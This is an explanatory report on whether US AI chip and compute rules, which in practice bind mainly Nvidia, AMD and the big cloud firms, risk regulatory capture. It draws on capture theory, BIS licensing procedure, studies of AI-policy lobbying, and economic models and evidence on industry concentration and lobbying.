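# Regulatory capture risk when AI compute rules bind only a few firms

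## Which firms do AI compute rules bind, and who makes the rules?

AI compute rules are laws and regulations that govern the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, and the data centres that house those chips. The United States writes the most far-reaching rules, mainly export controls, because American companies design most of the chips. The rules formally apply to anyone who ships or rents out enough computing power, but in practice they fall on a handful of companies: the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and the large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own most of the AI computing capacity that other firms rent.

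A regulator can easily find and inspect so few firms. But each firm could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how officials word a rule, and each knows its own chips and customers far better than those officials do. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when a regulated industry steers a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. Here, a bound firm is a company that a rule directly obliges to do or refrain from something. Does having few bound firms make oversight easier, or does it make the regulator depend on them?

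### Why governments regulate chips

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Training a model and running it to answer users both consist almost entirely of this arithmetic. The most ambitious projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at its release. A developer with half as many chips as a rival has to train a smaller model, wait longer, or run fewer experiments.

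Supply is tight at several points, so money alone does not solve the problem. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory in them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines that etch the circuits. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers.

Governments can control AI chips more easily than software or know-how, because few firms can make the chips and customs officers can, at least in principle, count them as they cross borders. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with the stated aim of keeping them from China's military and surveillance agencies.

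### The kinds of rule

Most of the restriction works through export licences, which are government permits to send a controlled item to a named buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants these licences and sets performance thresholds for chips. A company that wants to send a chip above the threshold to a restricted destination has to apply for a licence. The 2022 rules cut China off from chips such as Nvidia's A100. According to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), a second round of rules in October 2023 meant American vendors had to either apply for a licence or slow the chip down before shipping it. Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H20, to fall just under the threshold. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, when AMD also won clearance for its China chip,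 the MI308.

The exporter is responsible for getting a licence, so a server maker that exports machines containing Nvidia chips needs one too. In March 2026 a federal indictment accused a co-founder of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers, of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted servers to China through Malaysia. The case appears in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls. A cloud company that ships chips to its own data centre abroad is also an exporter and may need a licence, even if it doesn't sell them.

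A country cap instead limits the total computing power that can go to a given country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed such caps, restricting what chipmakers could sell and where cloud companies could build, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

Licences and caps apply to hardware, so they don't cover customers who rent computing power. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia or Virginia without any chip entering China. A know-your-customer duty would close part of that gap by making cloud companies verify who their customers are, much as banks do. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024. The Biden administration also restricted remote access in its final days, but Feith told senators in June 2026 that its successor had undone the restriction without replacing it.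 The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress at the time, would extend export-control law to rented computing. These rules would bind cloud companies and affect chip designers only through their customers.

The last kind of rule would change the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, another bill, is a response to smuggling. It would require makers of advanced chips to add technical measures that detect and prevent diversion to forbidden countries or users. The measure legislators have discussed most is location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China through 2025, a wide range because the trade is hard to observe. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A rule on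 chip features binds the designers, because only they can alter the hardware or the software that controls it.

Some governments also impose duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. These rules do not apply to chip suppliers.

### How a general rule lands on a few companies

These rules affect Nvidia most, even if they don't name it, because it supplies most AI computing power. Its share was about three-fifths as of 13 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at roughly 70%. Epoch AI, whose figures run to the end of 2025, put Nvidia's share at over 66% of the computing capacity in use but only about half of the chips sold, because its chips are more powerful on average.

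The numbers differ partly because they are measured differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the 66% figure, converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures theoretical peak performance, which can differ from real performance.

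Google comes second by volume, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei hold smaller shares. Export rules fall on AMD and much less on Google because, until 2026, Google was the only direct customer for its own chips, known as TPUs, and put them in its own data centres. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside buyers, including some in China. Huawei makes its chips through a separate supply chain that it built after American controls cut it off from TSMC, so an American licensing rule has little effect on its sales at home. Since Google and Amazon mostly supply themselves and Huawei is largely out of reach, the rules mainly bind Nvidia and AMD.

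The rule that BIS published in January 2026 set technical thresholds and conditions for chip sales to China in general terms, but the chips at issue were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

If Google starts selling large numbers of chips abroad, the number of firms with a direct stake in chip licences will grow, but only from two to three. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Rivals were already winning over some of Nvidia's customers when Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

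Nearly as few firms lead the cloud computing market, but their shares are more even. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each, then SpaceX with 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave with 2% each.

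Those figures cover all cloud services, including a lot of ordinary storage and web hosting. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Even the best-known AI developers mostly rent their computing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI has drawn its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A know-your-customer duty on half a dozen American cloud providers would therefore cover a large part of the world's AI development, though it would do less about a Chinese firm renting from a small Malaysian operator.

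### Who decides

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs civilian goods with military uses and lets BIS decide which items need a licence, for which destinations and users. The Act directs the government to consider the effect on the American economy before it imposes a control. An exporter who complains of lost sales is therefore raising something that officials are supposed to weigh, and the complaint alone does not suggest anything improper.

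Other parts of the Act make the process hard for outsiders to monitor. BIS must keep licence applications confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest. It can issue rules without the public comment period that most agencies must hold, and courts have little power to review them. The Act also forbids charging a fee for a licence application, which became awkward when the government began asking for a share of chip sales. Instead of publishing a rule, BIS can privately notify a company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Officials call these "is-informed" letters, and Feith mentions reports that some restricted dealings with one Chinese chip plant.

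The White House leads on the largest questions. The administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 exports to China, and BIS wrote the rule the following month. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Huawei to take the market. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and protective of national security all at once. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) sets out both positions. Sacks and McGuire disagree about what the public interest is, so the fact that a rule was loosened does not by itself show that Nvidia captured the people who loosened it.

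Congress can take back some of the power. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence for H200-class chips, and would ban sales of more powerful chips to China. The notice period is modelled on the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under that law but have never stopped a sale, because a president can veto the resolution. Khawam sees more value in the publicity and in the informal bargaining with committees that comes before formal notice.

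### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company. The steps below come from BIS's Export Administration Regulations and Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995.

Nvidia files its application through BIS's online system, listing the chip, quantity, price, buyer and intended use. Under the January 2026 rule, it must also certify, among other things, that the customer runs its own know-your-customer checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The review period begins when BIS registers the application.

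BIS has nine days to approve the application, deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy can review any application, and each has 30 days after referral to recommend an answer. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

BIS sets the standard that the reviewers apply. Before January 2026, the standard for an H200 going to China was a "presumption of denial", so Nvidia would almost certainly have been refused. The new rule replaced this with "case-by-case review". It also capped total shipments to China at 50% of each chip's sales in the United States. That cap would by Khawam's account still allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese plants were expected to produce in 2026.

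If the departments agree, BIS issues the licence, usually with conditions. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as a check on the buyer. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant first and allows 20 days for a reply. Rival firms and the public have no role in any of these stages.

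Even with a licence, chips bound for China under the new policy face a 25% tariff and need Beijing's approval. China had received no H200s as of April 2026, and Feith suspects that Chinese reluctance explains this as much as American strictness does.

Much of what the reviewers need to know comes from the applicant. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Even the 50% cap depends on the seller's own count of how many H200s it has sold at home. Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, and Epoch AI, which specialises in estimating them, gives ranges whose top is typically about twice the bottom. BIS has the legal power to demand sales records and would need to ask only two companies,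 but it would be relying on records that the companies keep themselves.

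## What counts as regulatory capture, and how can it be shown?

If BIS has to check a shipment cap against Nvidia's own sales records, it depends on Nvidia. That isn't yet capture, because Nvidia may keep honest records and BIS may enforce the cap strictly. People use "capture" for everything from bribery to a regulator who has merely come to agree with a company, so whether chip policy looks captured depends a good deal on the definition.

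### Regulation as a purchase

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. He held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which also gets most of the benefit. The article is now the standard citation for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

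Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer barriers to cash, and his example was the American quota on imported oil. The quota cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well, except that a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners to share it. The quota was officially justified by national defence, but Stigler answered that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits.

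Stigler also tried to measure an industry's influence. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He compared the limits across states and found that they were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. Good roads are a legitimate reason to allow heavier trucks, so the railways' interest explains only part of the pattern he found.

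Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses little and following every issue takes time. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). On that reasoning, two chip designers are about as well placed to organise as an industry can be. Studies of mergers and lobbying have tested whether industries with fewer firms do get their way more often. Stigler also noticed that politics tends to favour the small firms in an industry with many firms. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8%. Nvidia doesn't have many small competitors in chip design with which it would have to share political gains.

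Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made the theory less one-sided in 1976. In his model, an official wants political support from both producers and consumers. That support is M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. It falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. The official does best where M_p + M_π·π′(p) = 0, the point at which a slightly higher price would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from producers. This equation cannot hold at the price that maximises profit, because π′(p) is zero there while M_p is still negative. The official therefore sets a lower price, which gives the industry only part of what it wants. Officials who write chip rules likewise have to satisfy security-minded members of Congress as well as Nvidia, so under Peltzman's model one would expect a compromise that gives Nvidia some of what it wanted.

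In 1991, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled how an agency and a firm might collude without the legislature knowing. The firm knows its own costs, and agency officials sometimes discover that they are low. The legislature would pay the firm less if it knew this, so the firm gains when officials stay quiet and can reward them, perhaps with a later job. Their silence is valuable to the firm only while the legislature can't get the facts elsewhere. The legislature can respond by paying officials for honest reports or by reducing what the firm gains from their silence. In export control, the hidden fact might be where a shipment of chips actually ended up.

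It is unclear how well this theory describes real agencies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, has become the main reference on how to detect capture. In it, Carpenter and Moss complain that the book in which Laffont and Tirole developed their theory contains no empirical test of it.

### Influence without a bargain

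Stigler's industries and Laffont and Tirole's officials all trade something. Two law professors have described influence that needs no trade at all.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, draws on American rules on pollution and toxic chemicals to describe "information capture". Agencies must by law consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how much anyone may send. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can supply letters, data, memoranda and petitions until the agency's staff can't keep up. Public-interest groups run out of money to read it all and drop out, and the officials then hear mostly from one side. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no company is trying to manipulate anybody, because the law encourages everyone to send too much and gives them no reason to edit it.

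BIS can often skip the public comment stage, so it is less exposed to this kind of flood than an environmental agency, but more exposed to the opposite problem, in which officials have too few facts of their own and must take the firm's word. In this report, information capture means influence a firm gains because the regulator either relies on it for technical facts or cannot process the volume of information it supplies.

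The other account is about whom officials know and admire. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators lean towards people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He drew on laboratory experiments, including one in which researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and then labelled some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other participants offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

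Kwak thought much the same had happened between American bank regulators and banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. People moved easily between the two. From 2009 to mid-2010 alone, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, he writes, the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he thought was on that team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

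Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that status matters most where people find it hard to learn things for themselves. Chip design is surely such a field. But he doubts that anyone can usually prove cultural capture, and wrote that the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". An official who believes that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology may have picked up the idea over dinner with a chip executive. The official may instead have believed it for years, or have good evidence for it, and the resulting policy would be the same in each case.

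### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss add two conditions to the basic idea of capture: the industry must redirect regulation repeatedly or consistently, and it must do so through its own intent and action. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture should describe the public interest specifically enough that evidence could prove the description wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and that the industry pushed for this shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

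Many claims of capture run into difficulty over how to define the public interest. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar who wanted more rigour in discussions of capture, observed that one cannot say policy has departed from the public interest without first saying what that interest is, which raises a difficult counterfactual question. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests asking whether policy has departed from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

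The Export Control Reform Act is of limited use for judging whether a chip rule reflects capture. It makes economic harm a legitimate consideration, so a looser rule may be faithful to the Act. The government's stated reasons for a particular rule are usually more definite. If officials said a control was meant to keep advanced chips from China's military, one can at least ask whether a later change made it harder to do so.

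Showing that a rule benefits a firm is not enough to show capture. Stigler thought it nearly was, and advised researchers to infer a regulation's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. Their example is a safety standard for cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. But rules often persist because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public likes them.

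Suppose BIS raises its performance threshold, and Nvidia gains billions by selling China a chip that it couldn't sell before. Nvidia's lobbyists might have brought about the change. Or Huawei might have caught up, so that the old threshold no longer denied China anything. The president might have wanted a concession from Beijing in trade talks, or BIS might have made a mistake. Nvidia would gain the same amount in each case, so we can't tell from its gain which one happened.

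Evidence that an industry wanted to control its regulator does not prove capture, and neither does evidence that it benefited from regulation. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new railway regulator. He wrote that the Commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would come to see things the railways' way as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. Showing capture would still require looking at the Commission's later decisions.

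Very few cases meet the full standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. Stigler noted that the board had not admitted a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938, and a Justice Department official told Congress in 1975 that it used its discretion in favour of the firms it regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find that proof of action by the airlines themselves is still hard to find.

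They accept that such a strict test will miss some real capture, but prefer it because they think false accusations are far more common. The trade-off is worse for export controls than for most regulation, because BIS keeps licence applications confidential and the best evidence of what a firm did may never become public. A failure to prove capture at BIS is therefore only weak evidence that BIS is independent.

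The requirement of intent also excludes some of the influence that Wagner describes. If officials misjudge a chip because only Nvidia's engineers understand it, and nobody at Nvidia set out to mislead them, the public may suffer just as much, but Carpenter and Moss's definition would not count this as capture. It would also exclude a single favourable licence, because it requires a repeated or consistent pattern.

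### Weaker rules and closed markets

Stigler was writing about industries that wanted to be regulated. Airlines and truckers gained when the government kept new competitors out, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. Export controls, by contrast, cost Nvidia and AMD sales, so they have reason to want less regulation. When firms get a rule weakened below what the legislature intended or the public interest recommends, Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture. They think most plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Corrosive capture may leave the text of a rule unchanged, as when an agency attaches conditions to a licence and never checks whether they are met.

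Either could happen with compute rules. A duty on cloud companies to verify their customers would require software, lawyers and compliance staff, which Amazon could easily afford but which might ruin a small firm that rents out a few thousand chips. Legislators might also require location verification but leave its definition to officials, who could then define it by features that only one designer's chips have. A rule can have such effects and still be worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises later reflections in which Peltzman made this point about medicines and banks. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small ones can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

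Repeal may help if incumbents are using a rule to shut out rivals, but if they have been trying to get rid of the rule, repeal gives them what they wanted. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench the largest companies, and that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law on fraud, contracts and harm. Carpenter and Moss are wary of treating capture as a reason to deregulate. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect that weak capture is common. If a chip control has gaps but still slows China's military, it would be weakly captured at most, and the sensible response would be to close the gaps.

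They also think that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency on its own, because voters have had some say in it. By that reasoning, President Trump's announced decision to allow H200 sales is less likely to be capture than a quiet failure by BIS to enforce the conditions would be. This seems right, but lobbyists can influence a president too.

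### What studies of AI policy have found

Two studies have looked directly for regulatory capture in AI policy. They reach rather different conclusions about how serious it is, and neither is about export controls.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed participants a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss and in what terms) came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten, and companies withholding information or releasing it selectively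 in nine. Only one person mentioned the flood of paper that worried Wagner.

Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Most interviewees who discussed what capture might lead to feared that rules would be too weak. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought this was irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

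Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, and the paper warns against concluding that it was. The interviews also show how hard it is to agree on what the public interest is. Between them, the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

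Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sound far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which draws on news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, people moving between jobs in government and industry, and disregard for existing law. They then counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

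The results depended heavily on the source of the articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of those from the researchers' own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles out of 100 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they still disagreed on. This is a reasonable way to build a list of mechanisms, but it makes the total of 249 uncertain.

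A more basic problem is that the count includes articles that report a company lobbying, whether or not the lobbying changed anything. One of the mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing, which could include an official who was rightly convinced by a company's argument. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their counts alone can't support their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

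Interviews are evidence of what people believe about capture, which depends on who is interviewed. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?* summarises research on the views of finance professionals such as general counsels and chief risk officers. Most respondents thought the media had exaggerated capture. Experts from advocacy groups might well have said the opposite about the same regulators. Press coverage depends on what reporters can find out, and they can learn far more about a summit in Paris than about a confidential licence application.

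A claim about cause needs a comparison, and neither method supplies one. It would help to know what officials were planning before a company met with them, or how they treated a similar request from a firm with no lobbyists. Dated drafts of a rule, lobbying disclosures and public comments can sometimes show this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines public comments as a channel for evidence.

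### A checklist for compute rules

Carpenter and Moss treat the search for other causes as part of showing that the industry's action mattered. Chip policy has so many other possible causes, from trade talks to Huawei's progress, that the search deserves a step of its own. That makes four questions to ask about any compute rule:

- Goal: what public purpose did Congress or the agency give for the rule, and what would count as failing it?
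- Shift: did the rule or its enforcement move away from that purpose and towards a bound firm's interest, and did this happen more than once?
- Action: what did the firm do to bring the change about, and did it do so before officials had made up their minds?
- Rival explanation: would officials probably have made the same decision without the firm, because of their own beliefs, foreign policy, new facts about the technology, or plain error?

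## Do industries with fewer firms have more political influence?

In 1965 Mancur Olson explained why an industry may fail to lobby for something that every firm in it wants. When a government raises a tariff or loosens a rule, all the firms benefit, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and would bring an industry $100 million. With a hundred equal firms, each gains $1 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. With two, each gains $50 million, and either would profit even if it paid the whole cost.

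A firm that would get most of the gain from a rule change will often pay for lobbying even if the other firms contribute nothing. Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD, so if BIS were considering raising a performance threshold that restricted both companies, Nvidia would have good reason to lobby whether or not AMD joined in.

The legal scholar Tim Wu is among the writers on monopoly who draw a much broader conclusion from Olson. He argues that politics becomes more corrupt as industries become more concentrated, because fewer firms have to coordinate and each has more at stake. The political scientist Nolan McCarty and the law professor Sepehr Shahshahani tested Wu's argument in *Testing Political Antitrust* (2023), where they complain that the debate had until then been "largely data-free".

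### A model of two firms that merge

There is another reason to expect more lobbying from fewer firms, and it has to do with competition in the market. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, set it out in a model where firms first lobby a regulator and then compete to sell the same product. The price of the product is

P = A + R − Q

where A stands for the size of the market, Q is the total quantity the firms sell, and R is the boost that government policy gives to demand for their product. A tax on a foreign substitute would be one source of R. Each unit costs 1 to make.

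Without lobbying, the regulator would choose R = 0. Any other policy gives the regulator a loss of wR²/2, where w measures how much the regulator minds departing from the policy it prefers. Firms can make up for this loss with anything the regulator values, such as campaign money, useful information or a bribe. By a standard result in lobbying theory, the regulator chooses the R that maximises the industry's total profit minus the regulator's loss, and the firms' lobbying has to cover that loss.

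Take A − 1 = 10 and w = 1, and start with two firms. The first firm's profit is (10 + R − q₁ − q₂)q₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' quantities. It chooses q₁ so that 10 + R − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0. The other firm does the same, so each sells (10 + R)/3. Each unit then brings in (10 + R)/3 more than it cost, so each firm earns (10 + R)²/9. The regulator therefore maximises

2(10 + R)²/9 − R²/2.

At the maximum, 4(10 + R)/9 = R. Multiplying by 9 gives 40 + 4R = 9R, so R = 8. The regulator's loss is 8²/2 = 32.

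Now let the firms merge. A monopolist facing the same demand sells (10 + R)/2 and earns (10 + R)²/4, so the regulator maximises

(10 + R)²/4 − R²/2.

After the merger, (10 + R)/2 = R, so R = 10 and the loss is 10²/2 = 50. The merger raises the policy favour from 8 to 10, and the lobbying needed to obtain it from 32 to 50.

Lobbying pays off in both cases. Two firms together earn about 22 without help and 72 with R = 8, so they gain about 50 by spending 32. The merged firm earns 25 without help and 100 with it, so it gains 75 by spending 50.

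The merged firm wants more help because it keeps more of the benefit. At R = 8, one more unit of R would add 8 to the combined profit of two competing firms but 9 to the profit of a single firm. When demand rises, competing firms each produce more to win sales, which pushes the price back down and passes part of the gain to customers. The regulator in the model considers the whole industry's profit, so free-riding does not contribute to this result. Cowgill and colleagues point out that if firms did have trouble coordinating, a merger would also remove that problem, which would increase lobbying further.

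The same sum can be done for any number n of equal firms, whose combined profit is n(10 + R)²/(n + 1)².

| Number of equal firms | Policy favour (R) | Loss that lobbying must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |

With these made-up numbers, a third chip designer of equal size would cut lobbying spending almost in half. Market size has an even larger effect, because lobbying spending grows with the square of A − 1. If A − 1 doubles to 20, two firms get R = 16 and the loss rises from 32 to 128. Sales of AI chips have grown enormously since 2022, so the model would predict a surge in chipmakers' lobbying even if the number of chipmakers had stayed the same.

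### What happened after real mergers

Cowgill and colleagues studied whether lobbying rises when firms merge, using records of mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. Their sample was mostly listed American companies. If two companies merged in 2008, for example, the researchers added their lobbying together from the start of the data, so that they compared the same businesses before and after the merger. Otherwise, a merged firm would appear to lobby more simply because it combined two firms.

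They then estimated the effect of a merger in two ways. The first was an event study, which tracks each group's spending around the date of the merger and adjusts for its revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. The estimated increase in lobbying was about $70,000 per half-year. A weakness of this method is that firms choose when to merge, and something else happening at the same time might also lead them to lobby more.

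The other method uses the fact that mergers come in waves. Cowgill and colleagues predicted how many mergers each group of companies would go through, based on the industries it earned its revenue in and the number of mergers in those industries. Using only the differences in mergers that this prediction explained, they estimated that lobbying spending increased by $142,000 to $179,000 per half-year. They note that regulatory change can start a merger wave and could also increase lobbying directly, but their results were similar when they controlled for anything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year.

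The estimates range from roughly $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15% to 35% of what the merging firms had typically spent. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis that rise could have been due to chance.

Other results also fit the model. Mergers between companies in the same industry increased lobbying more than mergers across industries, as one would expect if firms lobby more because they have lost a competitor. The effect of mergers was large and clear among companies with above-median revenue, and small and uncertain among the rest. Most companies never lobby (84% of the groups in the sample did not), since hiring staff with the right contacts costs money before it brings any benefit. Mergers led some firms to start, raising the chance of setting up an in-house lobbying team by 1.5 percentage points in the event study and by about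 7 points in the merger-wave analysis.

Cowgill and colleagues checked whether the companies were lobbying to get the merger itself approved, and found little sign of extra spending in the six months before a deal closed. They also checked whether merged firms had come under political attack and were lobbying in self-defence. The share of a company's calls with investors that was about political risk did not rise after mergers.

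The researchers call their results "far from conclusive", and they did not study which policies the extra money was for or whether the firms got what they wanted. The results are also hard to apply to chips, because Nvidia became dominant mainly by outselling its rivals, and a company that grows this way changes in many respects at once. The merger study was designed to separate the effect of losing a competitor from the effect of growing larger, so it can't show how much lobbying to expect when both happen together.

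### Why the pattern disappears across industries

McCarty and Shahshahani examined nearly a million federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and did not find that concentrated industries lobbied more than others. Such a difference might be expected if concentration increases lobbying.

McCarty and Shahshahani measured the concentration of each sector's sales and lobbying with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' shares, so that two equal firms score 0.5 and a hundred equal firms score 0.01. Sectors with more concentrated sales had slightly less concentrated lobbying, though the relationship was often too weak to distinguish from chance. The two scores should rise together if a few firms that dominate a market also come to dominate its politics. McCarty and Shahshahani also tested Olson's logic more directly, by asking whether concentrated sectors spend a larger share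 of their revenue on lobbying, and estimated "a precise zero correlation".

They also found that a firm whose revenue grew by 1% increased its lobbying by 0.5% to 0.7%. Lobbying therefore takes a smaller share of revenue as firms grow, and this was equally true of the top four firms in a sector and the rest. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 biggest corporate lobbyers were also among the 100 biggest firms by revenue. Of the six technology companies they examined, Apple had the highest revenue in many of the years after 2010 but spent less on lobbying than any of the others except Twitter.

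These results are hard to reconcile with the merger study. If two equal firms merged and only size changed, the new firm would have twice the revenue of each old one. On McCarty and Shahshahani's figures, it would spend about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much on lobbying as each old firm did, so total spending would fall by 19% to 30%. Cowgill and colleagues found that total spending rose by 15% to 35% after mergers.

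The merger study is probably the better guide to what happens when a market loses a competitor, because it follows the same businesses over time. In a comparison across sectors, all the other differences between, say, banking and hotels could also affect the result. The sectors are also very broad. McCarty and Shahshahani had concentration data for only 12 of 20, and the ones they left out included manufacturing, which covers chipmaking. Their concentration figures came from a government census taken every five years, so they used the 2012 figures for every year up to 2017. Data this coarse could easily miss a real effect in a narrow market such as AI chips.

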